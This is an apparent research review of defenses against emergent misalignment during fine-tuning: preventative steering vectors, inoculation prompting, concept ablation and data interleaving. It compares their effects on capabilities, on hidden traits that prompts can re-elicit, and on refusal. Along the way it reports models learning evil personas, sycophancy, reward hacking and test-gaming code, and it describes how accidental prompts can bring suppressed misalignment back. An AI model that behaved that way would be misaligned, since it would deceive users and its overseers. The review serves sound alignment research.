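In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) updated the vector at every training step so that it kept matching the model as the weights changed. During training, they gave the model each problem both on its own and with half of the solution as a hint. They trained the vector to make answers written with the hint more likely when the hint was missing, and left it on at inference.

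The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 39.50% of problems with the vector and 35.72% without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 35.66%, so nearly all of the improvement over that came from steering at inference. The vector also raised the score on a programming test from 16.13% to 18.77%, although they had trained it only on mathematics.

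The model in this experiment never trained with the vector present, so this was ordinary inference-time steering. The fall to 44.43% on GSM8K is therefore better evidence about using an average difference between texts as a steering vector than about steering finished models in general. Most trait vectors are also average differences, so they may have the same weakness, but none of these experiments trained a vector to suppress a trait while protecting accuracy.

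## Skills that fine-tuning fails to learn when a trait vector is added

Adding a trait vector during fine-tuning can keep a model from learning what the developer wanted to teach it. This loss may not show up in MMLU scores. In the fact-learning experiment by Runjin Chen and Arditi, accuracy on the new facts fell from 93% to 79% while MMLU scores stayed roughly steady. Two other groups tested an "evil" vector and found results ranging from no loss to a complete failure to learn, depending on what the training examples contained and whether the model learned from fixed texts or from its own practice answers.

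### Five defenses against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues looked for a defense that a company could apply to every fine-tuning job its customers submit. It would have to prevent broad misalignment and still let customers teach the model new things. They compared five:

- A *KL penalty* raises the loss when the model's predictions drift from those of the original model.
- A *feature-distance penalty* does the same when its activations drift, measured at every fifth layer.
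- Preventative steering adds an "evil" vector at layer 20, with a coefficient of 5.
- *Interleaving* mixes harmless conversations into the training data, here 5% extra.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant.

They tested these on four sets of bad answers, with 5,400 training examples from each. One set contains Python code with hidden security holes. The other three contain legal, medical and security advice that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote to be subtly harmful.

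After fine-tuning on each set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was tested for two kinds of misalignment. The test for *broad* misalignment used eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, unrelated to the training topic. The test for *narrow* misalignment used 30 questions from the same field as the training data. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

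Kaczér and colleagues want broad misalignment to be low and narrow misalignment to stay high, because the narrow behavior, such as giving bad medical advice, is what the model is being fine-tuned to learn. Some customers have good reasons to want a narrow behavior that looks bad, such as a security firm that needs examples of flawed code for training its staff. The narrow score also shows whether a defense suppresses only the broad trait or blocks the narrow behavior too.

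The table averages their results over the four sets. All figures are percentages of answers.

| Defense (7-billion-parameter model) | Broad misalignment | Incoherent answers to the broad questions | Narrow misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Interleaving, random data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
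| Interleaving, selected data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |

Preventative steering prevented the most broad misalignment and made the answers much more coherent, but it also reduced the narrow behavior by about a third. Only the KL penalty reduced it more.

The loss depended heavily on the dataset and was larger in a 32-billion-parameter version of the model:

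| Training data | Narrow misalignment, 7B, no defense | 7B, steering | 32B, no defense | 32B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 51.6 | 51.3 | 56.7 | 46.3 |
| Legal advice | 22.7 | 3.9 | 31.3 | 0.9 |
| Medical advice | 51.7 | 29.7 | 64.3 | 3.2 |
| Security advice | 16.8 | 6.2 | 25.3 | 2.1 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, but a fall from 64.3% to 3.2% is far too large to be explained by variation between runs. Incoherent answers don't count as bad, but on the legal questions steering also cut their share in the smaller model, from 31.9% to 6.0%. Most of the missing bad answers had therefore been replaced by coherent ones that the judge rated less harmful.

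Steering interfered much less with learning to write insecure code than with learning to give bad advice. This may be because the evil vector comes from answers that give malicious advice in ordinary prose, and bad legal advice probably overlaps with that direction more than a flawed database query does. Kaczér and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would fit the earlier two-number example, in which the weights fail to learn the part of a task that lies along the vector.

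### Harmless lessons

Most developers would be happy if their model failed to learn bad legal advice, so failing to learn a harmless task would matter more. Kaczér and colleagues made a harmless task by changing the meaning of arithmetic symbols. In the first version, plus and times swap meanings, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Two harder versions change more of the symbols.

The original model got at most 1% of these altered problems right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its scores on the three versions to 30.0%, 34.3% and 37.7%, and fine-tuning with the evil vector raised them to 34.9%, 31.8% and 39.2%. These are single runs, and the differences go both ways, so adding the vector had no clear effect. The KL penalty prevented the model from learning any of the three versions. It penalizes every departure from the original model's predictions, including those needed to get these problems right.

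The second task was to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that rarely appears in fine-tuning data. Here steering raised accuracy, averaged over five runs at each strength, from 40.7% without steering to 42.5% with a coefficient of 1, 45.1% with 2 and 48.9% with 5. Kaczér and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the vector may have reduced overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning something that carries over to new ones. If so, a random vector of the same length might help equally well, but they didn't try one.

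A model can therefore still learn a harmless skill when an evil vector is added during fine-tuning, at least if the training data doesn't also teach evil. Learning swapped symbols or Faroese has no obvious connection with evil, whereas learning new facts may overlap with hallucination.

### Why reinforcement learning failed

The worst result in the comparison also came from a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 1,000 GSM8K problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model wrote four answers to each problem. A judge model rewarded correct answers and reasoning written out in a set format before the final number.

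The table gives accuracy on 100 new problems, averaged over three runs. The trained models took this test with the vector or prompt removed.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.7% |
| GRPO with steering, coefficient 1 | 66.0% |
| GRPO with steering, coefficient 5 | 38.3% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.1 | 87.7% |
| GRPO with interleaving, 5% random data | 91.3% |
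| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 91.0% |

With a coefficient of 1, the model ended up no better than before training, and with a coefficient of 5 it lost 28 points. The standard deviation between runs was about 10 points in both cases, but the steered results were still far below those from ordinary training.

Kaczér and colleagues found that rewards collapsed during steered training. Accuracy on the practice problems was zero and about 11% in the two steered settings, compared with 93% for ordinary GRPO. They don't give a mechanism for the collapse.

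The most likely cause is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training text. If a vector disrupts the model, its answers get worse, and there are no better ones to train on. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are fixed, so they still contain the right answers however badly the vector disrupts the model.

GRPO makes this worse. As *The Halt Vector* (2026) explains, the algorithm makes answers more likely if they score above their group's average, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all its answers score the same. Suppose each answer is scored right or wrong, and the model is right 66% of the time. About 80% of groups of four will then contain both right and wrong answers. If steering cuts the model's accuracy to 5%, only about 19% will. A disruptive vector could make every problem hard for the model, and Tiejin Chen and colleagues note that groups without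 a useful comparison are most common on the hardest problems.

This can explain why the model failed to improve, but not why it got worse with a coefficient of 5, since a model that learned nothing would have stayed at about 66%. The judge also gave partial credit for format, so two wrong answers could earn different rewards, and training may have improved layout rather than correctness. Training may also have changed the weights to counteract the vector, leaving a harmful shift once the vector was removed. With a coefficient of 1, this shift may have been smaller, partly because Kaczér and colleagues tested the version of each model that had earned the highest reward during training. If rewards soon collapsed, that version could have had very little training.

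The model still learned mathematics when a prompt asked for an evil assistant, so the request for evil doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. Sampling from a steered model doesn't always stop learning either. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, steered practice answers improved mathematical reasoning, but the vectors were short, and every group also included answers written without steering. *VSPO* (2026) also builds steering into GRPO, using the variation it creates to shape the model's behavior.

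One could test this simply by letting the model write its practice answers without the vector and adding the vector only when the optimizer updates the weights. If accuracy recovered, bad practice answers would be the cause. Repeating the original run with a random vector of the same length would show whether the failure depends on the evil direction. Few such experiments have been done. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which compares ways to stop models from exploiting loopholes in their rewards, covers penalties and inoculation prompting but not steering vectors. The evidence for this failure so far comes from one small model, one vector and one set of problems, but it is enough to justify testing a steered reinforcement-learning run carefully before relying on it.

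### Adding selected data instead of a vector

Kaczér and colleagues prefer interleaving, which mixes extra examples into the fine-tuning data, to steering, provided the developer chooses those examples well. Adding randomly chosen conversations prevented most broad misalignment but did not improve coherence. When they added 20% extra data instead of 5%, a third of the model's answers after training on legal advice were incoherent.

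Their selection method needs a few models that someone has deliberately misaligned. For each candidate conversation, it measures how badly those models predict the answer and how badly the original model does:

gap = (average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the original model) / loss of the original model

The method also adds a small constant to the denominator so that very low losses don't produce enormous gaps. Suppose the original model has a loss of 1.0 on two conversations, and the misaligned models average 1.6 on the first and 1.1 on the second. The gaps are 0.6 and 0.1, so the method picks the first. The paper calls this a perplexity gap because perplexity rises with the loss.

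A model that turns evil will predict the selected conversations badly, which raises its loss. Adding them to the training data therefore penalizes the bad persona without intervening on the activations. Many of the conversations with the largest gaps were refusals, which misaligned models rarely write. Training on these made answers to ordinary questions less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues removed the refusals.

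On the 7-billion-parameter model, selected data cut broad misalignment almost as much as steering did, while leaving the narrow behavior intact and not harming the swapped-symbol or Faroese tasks. By the paper's estimate, scoring 10,000 candidates takes less than an hour on one GPU, and a company can reuse the scores for every customer. The reinforcement learning experiments interleaved random conversations and didn't test selected ones.

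The case for selection is weaker in the larger model. Broad misalignment averaged 30.3% without a defense, 4.5% with selected data and 0.6% with steering. Selected data left the share of incoherent answers at 7.7%, the same as with no defense, while steering cut it to 0.2%. A simpler kind of interleaving looks at least as good as selection at this size. Adding the original model's own answers to randomly chosen prompts to the training data cut broad misalignment to 5.1% and incoherence to 1.8%, with almost no loss of narrow behavior.

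Other methods can also prevent the trait, sometimes with little loss on the target task. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies internal features that control emergent misalignment and keeps training from strengthening them. It reports up to 95% less misalignment with no loss on the target task, though the misalignment can return if training continues long enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) stops training early. Models learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before emergent misalignment appeared, and in 71% of cases stopping in time avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task.

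### The capital-letters test

In Kaczér and colleagues' narrow tasks, the lesson is itself harmful, so blocking it could be part of blocking the trait. Grant and colleagues avoided this problem by combining a harmless lesson with a harmful trait in the same examples. They converted every answer in their most extreme set of evil answers to capital letters. A defense that blocked only the trait would produce a model that writes harmless answers in capitals.

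Success on the harmless lesson is the percentage of letters that are capitals, which can be counted without a judge. Without a defense, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 99.4% of its letters as capitals and had an evil score of 91.9. With the evil vector added at a coefficient of 2, the evil score fell to 37.5, but the percentage of capitals also fell, to 50.8%.

The researchers chose the coefficient using one set of questions and reported results on another. The table gives the capitals score for both sets and the other scores for the second set only.

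| Coefficient | Capitals, first set | Capitals, second set | Evil score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 98.5% | 93.2 | 80.3 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 81.9 | 79.8 |
| 1 | 97.2% | 96.5% | 61.1 | 79.1 |
| 1.5 | 79.4% | 80.5% | 45.7 | 78.7 |
| 2 | 50.8% | 57.9% | 32.5 | 82.6 |
| 2.5 | 29.7% | 21.7% | 21.6 | 85.6 |
| 3 | 11.5% | 11.5% | 18.4 | 86.8 |
| 6 | 3.2% | 4.1% | 4.3 | 90.5 |
| 9 | 9.0% | 11.0% | 1.4 | 89.3 |

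Raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 lowered the evil score by 32 points and the use of capitals by only 2. After that, further reductions in evil came with much larger losses of capitals. Going from 2 to 2.5 lowered evil by 11 more points and capitals by 36. At a coefficient of 6, the model showed barely any of the trait and used about as many capitals as ordinary prose.

Coherence gave no warning of this. It rose from 80.3 to 90.5 as the harmless lesson disappeared.

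Capital letters have nothing to do with evil, so the loss needs an explanation. Grant and colleagues describe the model as absorbing the content and the style together. Every training example had both, so the model may have learned a single habit of answering like an evil character who writes in capitals. A vector that blocks the character would then block the capitals too. Or, as with the new facts, the model may have learned to write in capitals but be able to do so only when the vector is present.

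How much the model fails to learn depends on the vector. When the researchers made capital letters the unwanted trait and Spanish the harmless lesson, adding the capitals vector at a coefficient of 1 blocked the capitals, and the model still learned Spanish almost completely. A vector for pirate speech blocked capitals as well as pirate speech. The hallucination vector did worst, cutting capitals from 99% to 65% at a coefficient of 9 while lowering the hallucination score only from 99.8 to 96.0.

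Three other models kept more capitals when Grant and colleagues used an evil vector on them, but they also kept more of the evil trait. The last column of the table below uses the previous table to estimate how many capitals the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model would keep at the same evil score.

| Model | Coefficient | Evil score | Capitals | Qwen2.5-7B at the same evil score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
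| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 42.0 | 98% | about 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 49.1 | 97% | about 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 67.6 | 93% | about 97% |

At matched suppression, the trade-off is clearly milder in Qwen3-4B and Llama. In Qwen2.5-14B, it is no milder.

### Choosing a strength

Suppose a developer has only the evil data in capitals and wants a model that keeps at least 75% of its letters in capitals. The developer trains one model at each coefficient in the table and tests them on the first set of questions. The share of capitals is 79.4% at a coefficient of 1.5 but only 50.8% at 2, so the developer picks 1.5. On the second set, that model writes 80.5% of its letters in capitals. Its evil score is 45.7, about half of what it would be without steering.

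That is still much too evil to release. The lowest coefficient in the table that brings the evil score below 20 is 3, which leaves only 11.5% capitals. No coefficient in the table meets both requirements, so the developer needs cleaner data or another defense. At about 15 minutes a run, finding this out takes around two hours of computing. If the developer had tested only the evil score and MMLU, a coefficient of 6 or 9 would have looked best.

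The best coefficient also changes with the data. Kaczér and colleagues used 5 throughout because it prevented broad misalignment most reliably, but 1.5 gave a better balance on the medical data. It removed 93% of the broad misalignment and kept 96% of the narrow behavior, while a coefficient of 5 kept only 57% of the narrow behavior. No coefficient achieved a similar balance on the legal data, where even a coefficient of 1 removed 40% of the narrow behavior and only 63% of the broad misalignment.

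Weak steering can leave a model less coherent than strong steering or no steering. After training on insecure code with a steering coefficient of 1, 55% of the model's answers to the broad questions were incoherent, compared with 19% without steering and 3% with a coefficient of 5.

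## Prompts and ablation used during training for the same purpose

During fine-tuning, a developer can keep a model from learning an unwanted trait by adding a trait vector (preventative steering), asking for the trait in the prompt, or removing a direction from the activations. If the last two methods also preserve useful skills, preventative steering probably does little harm to capabilities because it happens during training, not because it uses a vector. Most of the evidence supports this explanation. Prompts preserve useful skills about as well as vectors do, and both block those skills when they are strong enough.

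### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting, which requests the unwanted trait only during training, can suppress one habit while preserving another that appears in the same examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

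As with preventative steering, training puts less pressure on the weights to learn what the prompt already supplies. Anthropic describes preventative steering as a variant of inoculation prompting, although the two affect the gradient differently.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured how well models still learned useful skills. Each of their four datasets taught a skill and a bad habit together.

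| Model | Skill | Bad habit | Effect of inoculation on the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Solving programming problems | Writing code that passes only the visible test | More correct solutions |
| Llama 3 8B | Rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings when a review mentions ambiance | Best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user's answer | Small loss with most prompts |
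| Qwen2-7B | Writing persuasive replies | Being insulting | Slight gain with the prompts that worked |

The first two results are weaker evidence about side effects than they seem. A model that cheats on tests or rates reviews by a misleading cue gets answers wrong, so preventing the habit directly raises accuracy. The divisor task is a better test because agreeing with the user doesn't affect problems where the user proposes no answer. On those problems, most of the successful prompts slightly reduced accuracy, though they improved it on a different arithmetic task.

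Small changes in wording can ruin the method. On the divisor task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues found that prompts tend to work better if they elicit the unwanted behavior more strongly before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts elicited the behavior, so they couldn't use the correlation to choose one.

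They also tried inoculation on clean data, which contained no unwanted behavior to prevent. It didn't significantly reduce performance on any of the four tasks. But inoculation on the Reddit posts they used for persuasive writing made the model worse at following instructions in general, which the task score didn't show.

### Prompts and vectors at the same cost

Grant and colleagues compared the two methods on their evil answers in capital letters. They weakened the prompt defense by drawing each example's prompt at random from a larger set, and chose the settings at which each method kept about half of the capitals:

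| Defense | Capitals | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 91.9 |
| Inoculation prompting, three prompts | 54.8% | 31.5 |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 2 | 50.8% | 37.5 |

The prompts did slightly better on both measures, but the difference is too small to mean much, since changing the test questions alone moved the steered model's evil score by 5 points. A single prompt prevented nearly all of the evil trait but also blocked the capitals, as a larger steering coefficient did.

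This comparison may be a little unfair to prompting, because Grant and colleagues trained the model to predict the prompt as well as the answer, which they found makes inoculation block harmless lessons more strongly. Tan and colleagues trained on the answers alone, which is closer to what many developers do.

Vectors have a clearer advantage over prompts when the model already has the trait. Steering almost completely corrected the mildly evil model, whereas further training of the same model with a single inoculation prompt lowered its score from 34.3 by an average of only 8.7 points.

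Riché and colleagues compared prompting and steering on nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, such as speaking French and emergent misalignment. On average, neither was better at both keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The results varied so much between pairs that the averages are uncertain.

Prompting did badly when the model couldn't or wouldn't show the trait on request. Riché and colleagues tested this with a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech it refused to write, and sycophancy in a model that hadn't learned to follow instructions. Steering worked well against the cipher and hate speech but not against sycophancy.

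Their own method, the *inoculation adapter*, worked in all three cases without a prompt or a vector. They first train a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait, then attach it, frozen, while a second adapter learns the task. Afterwards they discard the first adapter. On average, this suppressed the unwanted trait more than steering did, but it also kept less of the wanted one. A random adapter of the same size gave about the same result as no defense. These methods all make the model show the trait during training, and how they do it seems to matter less.

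### Four more tasks

A 2026 benchmark tested prompting and steering on several other kinds of fine-tuning, averaging its main results over three training runs. One task was the divisor problems, again with Gemma 2B. Steering left the model less sycophantic than prompting did and didn't reduce its accuracy in mathematics. But this depended on the prompts used to build the vector. One built from prompts resembling the training task removed almost all of the sycophancy, while one built from more general prompts did worse than inoculation prompting.

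Two other tasks concerned emergent misalignment. One trained Qwen3-32B on 6,000 trivia questions with obviously false answers, and the other trained Mistral-Small-24B on about 1,000 examples of exploiting loopholes to earn a reward. Both defenses cut the rate of misaligned answers to zero or near zero.

The two tasks can't show which defense is better, because the rate of misaligned answers was low even without a defense (2.6% for Qwen and 1.4% for Mistral) and the test had only eight questions. A model that gave misaligned answers to one question 11% of the time and never to the other seven would average 1.4%. A commenter on the benchmark made this objection and pointed out that sampling more answers to the same eight questions wouldn't fix it. The commenter also said that in the original research on emergent misalignment, the rate fell by about two-thirds when the researchers switched from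 these eight questions to a new set.

The effects were much larger in the toy language tasks. Mistral was trained on mathematics problems with answers in an equal mix of Spanish, French and German. The finished model used less Spanish when a Spanish vector was added during training than it did with the best of six prompting setups. Adding the Spanish and French vectors together made the model answer almost entirely in German, while the matching prompts had a much weaker effect.

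Vectors are also easier to reverse than prompts. Subtracting the Spanish vector during training made the finished model use much more Spanish, as the toy model of the optimizer predicts. The prompt "never speak Spanish" instead reduced Spanish, perhaps because mentioning Spanish still primes the model to use it. Reversal doesn't always work, though, since subtracting an "evil" vector while Qwen trained on false answers didn't make Qwen more misaligned.

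The benchmark paper cautions that prompting could still be the better choice for frontier models, where it may suppress traits more effectively or interfere less with gains in capability. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and accuracy on simple mathematics measures only a small part of what a frontier model learns in training.

### Removing a direction instead of adding one

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, or CAFT, takes a trait direction out of the activations while the model trains. With a single direction v, it replaces each activation h with

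h′ = h − ((h·v) / (v·v)) v

With v = (3, 1) and h = (2, 5), as in the first worked example, h·v is 11 and v·v is 10, so CAFT subtracts 1.1 times v from h and leaves h′ = (−1.3, 3.9). The new activation has no component along v, since (−1.3 × 3) + (3.9 × 1) = 0. The model therefore can't use information along that direction in anything it computes from h′.

The developer first has to find the directions to remove. Riché and colleagues describe the original method as comparing activations before and after fine-tuning on the task to find the main directions in which they changed. A person or another model then reads examples that strongly activate each direction and picks the directions that represent the unwanted concept. The developer removes these directions only during training.

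CAFT can have the same effect as preventative steering, although it looks like the opposite. If h is (−2, 1), it points away from the trait, with h·v = −5. The formula then *adds* half of v, giving (−0.5, 1.5). If a model's activations normally point away from evil, CAFT would therefore push them toward evil throughout training, much as adding an evil vector would.

CAFT also changes the gradient. Because h′ has no component along v, the optimizer gets no signal to move the activation in that direction. After a commenter suggested that only the change in activations might matter, Casademunt, first author of the CAFT paper, tested the two effects separately on a Qwen model and a Mistral model.

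| Version | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Full CAFT | Reduced misalignment | Reduced misalignment |
| Change the activations only | Nearly as good as full CAFT | No better than ordinary fine-tuning |
| Change the gradient only | Did not work | Recovered most of the effect |

Casademunt then replaced the ablation with ordinary steering, using the average component of each model's activations along the CAFT directions. In the model where changing the activations had been enough, subtracting this average worked. Ablation also subtracts it on average, so CAFT was probably acting as preventative steering there. In the other model, adding the average worked, which suggests that ablation was pushing the activations away from misalignment and that the missing gradient protected the model. In both models, Casademunt had to multiply the average by about three to five to get close to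 the full effect.

It is unclear why blocking the gradient worked in only one model. Casademunt suggests that a model can compensate for the block if later layers respond more strongly to the direction, or if it uses a different direction with a similar effect. The model where blocking worked may have had no easy alternative. Grant and colleagues' Qwen model apparently had one, since it became just as evil when they removed the part of the gradient along the evil vector.

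Casademunt's tests measured misalignment, not capability. In nine comparisons by Riché and colleagues, CAFT gave a worse average trade-off between the wanted and unwanted traits than prompting or steering. Riché and colleagues used a modified version of CAFT that took its directions from the inoculation adapter, so the original might do somewhat better or worse.

### Which method to use

Prompting is the easiest method to try. It needs no access to the model's activations, so a customer who fine-tunes a model through a web service can use it. Because it doesn't directly modify the activations, they can still serve as a more independent check on whether the training worked. Prompting makes sense when the model readily shows the trait on request.

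Preventative steering is more useful when the model refuses to show the trait, when the trait is hard to put into words, or when the model already has it. A developer can also adjust the steering strength smoothly and combine several vectors.

Casademunt suggests CAFT for cases where the model shouldn't use a piece of information at all, whichever way it points. In the restaurant reviews, for example, a developer might remove the direction for "mentions ambiance" so that the model has to judge the rest of the review. This would require finding every direction that carries the information. For emergent misalignment, Casademunt thinks steering may work better, because the model may need to notice that the training data is misaligned in order to predict it well.

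### What happens when the prompt or vector returns

A model may still have a trait that it stops showing when the training prompt is removed. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

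This doesn't show that inoculation made matters worse, because a model trained on the same advice without inoculation might obey the prompt just as often. Wichers and colleagues made that comparison on their own tasks. When they restored the prompt, four of six inoculated models showed no more of the bad habit than models trained without inoculation, and the other two showed more. Inoculation therefore seems to keep a trait out of ordinary answers but leave the model able to show it.

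Prompts that don't ask for the trait are a bigger problem, since a user could trigger it by accident. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment in a model inoculated while learning to write insecure code. Riché and colleagues got similar results from prompts that only shared a keyword with the training prompt or meant the opposite. They found no such accidental triggers with their plain inoculation adapters in the three setups they examined most closely.

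Kwon and colleagues looked for what such triggers have in common. For each prompt, they compared the model's activations just before its answer with its activations on the inoculated training examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the similarity between them had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how much misalignment the prompt brought back, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. For a model inoculated against capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. Text similarity probably failed there because a prompt that forbids capitals is worded much like one that requires them.

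Preventative steering may also be vulnerable to this, even though users can't type a steering vector. A trait vector is computed from the activations that trait-inducing prompts produce, so those prompts could partly recreate the conditions of steered training. In the 2026 benchmark, adding the inoculation prompt at test time brought out less sycophancy in the steered Gemma model than in the inoculated one, and less misalignment in Qwen. In Mistral, the two methods performed about the same. This test favors steering, because the steered models had never trained with that prompt. Adding the vector back at test time would be a fairer test, but when the researchers tried this with Qwen, the vector produced little misalignment even in a model trained without a defense.

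*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that training with a fixed prompt can make a model show any learned trait less when the prompt is missing, including the trait the developer wanted. Varying the prompt's wording during training reduces the problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don’t Inoculate Everything* likewise attributes both weaker learning of the wanted trait and accidental triggers to using the same prompt on every example.

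Some of the capitals missing from Grant and colleagues' models may therefore be hidden rather than unlearned, but a developer would still need a way to bring them out without also bringing out the trait.

Further training can make the trait harder to bring back. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah followed inoculation with consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with or without a particular cue in the prompt. This reduced the misalignment that the inoculation prompt and related prompts could still trigger.

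## Repeat tests on other traits and models, and changes in refusal

The fact-learning experiment used one vector on one small model, so preventative steering's small effect on capability may not apply to other cases. Two groups have since tried the method on more traits and models. MMLU scores again showed little or no drop where researchers measured them, but the steering often left much of the trait in place. It also changed how readily some models refuse harmful requests, which MMLU and coherence scores don't measure.

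### An audit of three models

In an audit from November 2026, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that teaches either sycophancy or hallucination. During training they added the matching trait vector at a single layer, with coefficients from 0 to 3. The original models had trait scores between 4 and 34, and fine-tuning without steering raised them to between 89 and 100. The table gives the trait scores at the highest coefficient and each model's range of MMLU accuracy across all runs.

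| Model | Sycophancy score (layer steered) | Hallucination score (layer steered) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 (20) | 77.3 (16) | 69.6–70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 (16) | 94.6 (16) | 58.0–62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 (34) | 70.0 (27) | 74.7–76.2% |

For any one model and trait, MMLU accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points as the coefficient rose from 0 to 3. Coherence stayed about the same or rose slightly.

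Llama's MMLU scores span 4.9 points because they cover both traits. If the scores for each trait span at most 2.1 points, the two sets can't overlap, so every Llama model trained on one dataset must have scored below every Llama model trained on the other, regardless of steering. The choice of training data therefore also affected MMLU, probably at least as much as the vector did.

Llama's flat MMLU scores under hallucination steering are weak evidence that steering preserves capability, because the steering hardly worked. The hallucination score was still 94.6 at the highest coefficient. Llama's sycophancy result is more informative, because the vector greatly reduced that score, to 27.9, and MMLU still barely changed.

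Tang and colleagues may not have used the best layers for Qwen2.5-14B. They took the layers for the two smaller models from earlier research, but nobody had tested the 14-billion-parameter model, so they chose layers at the same relative depth as in the 7-billion-parameter one. They also trained each version only once.

### Why the audit doesn't test the MMLU gap

The audit supports the original claim that preventative steering preserves MMLU scores. It can't support the claim that inference-time steering lowers them more, because Tang and colleagues measured only the trait and coherence under inference-time steering.

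Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the original models instead of the fine-tuned ones. Those models' trait scores started at 34 or less, and steering lowered most of the scores below 6. With preventative steering, scores started at 89 or more and never fell below 27.9. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't bring the two methods to the same trait score.

They used the original models because the vectors came from those models' activations, and because this kept the effects of fine-tuning out of the result. That makes sense for studying what a vector does, but a developer choosing between the two methods has a fine-tuned model with a bad trait. According to Anthropic's summary of the original research, the researchers worked with such a model, subtracting the vector after training had finished.

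Fixing this would take little work, because Tang and colleagues already have the models they fine-tuned without steering. They could subtract the vector from the sycophantic Qwen2.5-7B until its sycophancy score fell to 59.8, then compare its MMLU accuracy with that of the preventatively steered model with the same score. Repeating this for each model and trait would give six comparisons at matched suppression.

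The audit's one large loss at inference came when Tang and colleagues subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama at a coefficient of 3, and coherence fell to 40%. Coherence stayed above 89% in the other five combinations of model and trait. The coefficient of 3 was at the top of the range, so a lower one might have removed the trait with less damage. But hallucination was also the most damaging trait to subtract in earlier single-layer tests on Qwen, and the fact-learning experiment used a hallucination vector too, so subtracting this kind of vector seems unusually risky.

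### Changes in refusal

Tang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether preventative steering changes how readily a model helps with harmful requests, and they used three tests to measure this. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and a classifier counts how many the model answers harmfully. In StrongREJECT, a judge model scores the answers to harmful requests against a rubric. XSTest mainly tests for exaggerated refusal, but it includes unsafe prompts, and Tang and colleagues counted how often the models complied with those. Lower scores are safer on all three tests.

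The table shows how the results changed between coefficients of 0 and 3. A dash means that the paper's text gives no figure.

| Vector and model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | fell to near zero | leveled off at 25–30% |
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | fell | – |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | fell to near zero | leveled off at 37–43% |
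| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 17% → 5% | rose slightly |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | – | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 67% → 61% | 42% → 59% |

The hallucination vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the drop in harmful answers had occurred by a coefficient of 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96 on every model. A developer who checked only the hallucination score would have concluded that the vector had almost no effect.

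In this case the side effect was welcome, though incomplete. Both Qwen models still complied with a quarter or more of the unsafe XSTest prompts even once they were refusing nearly all of the HarmBench requests. Llama's compliance rate on HarmBench fell to 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 but was back up to 22.0% at 3.

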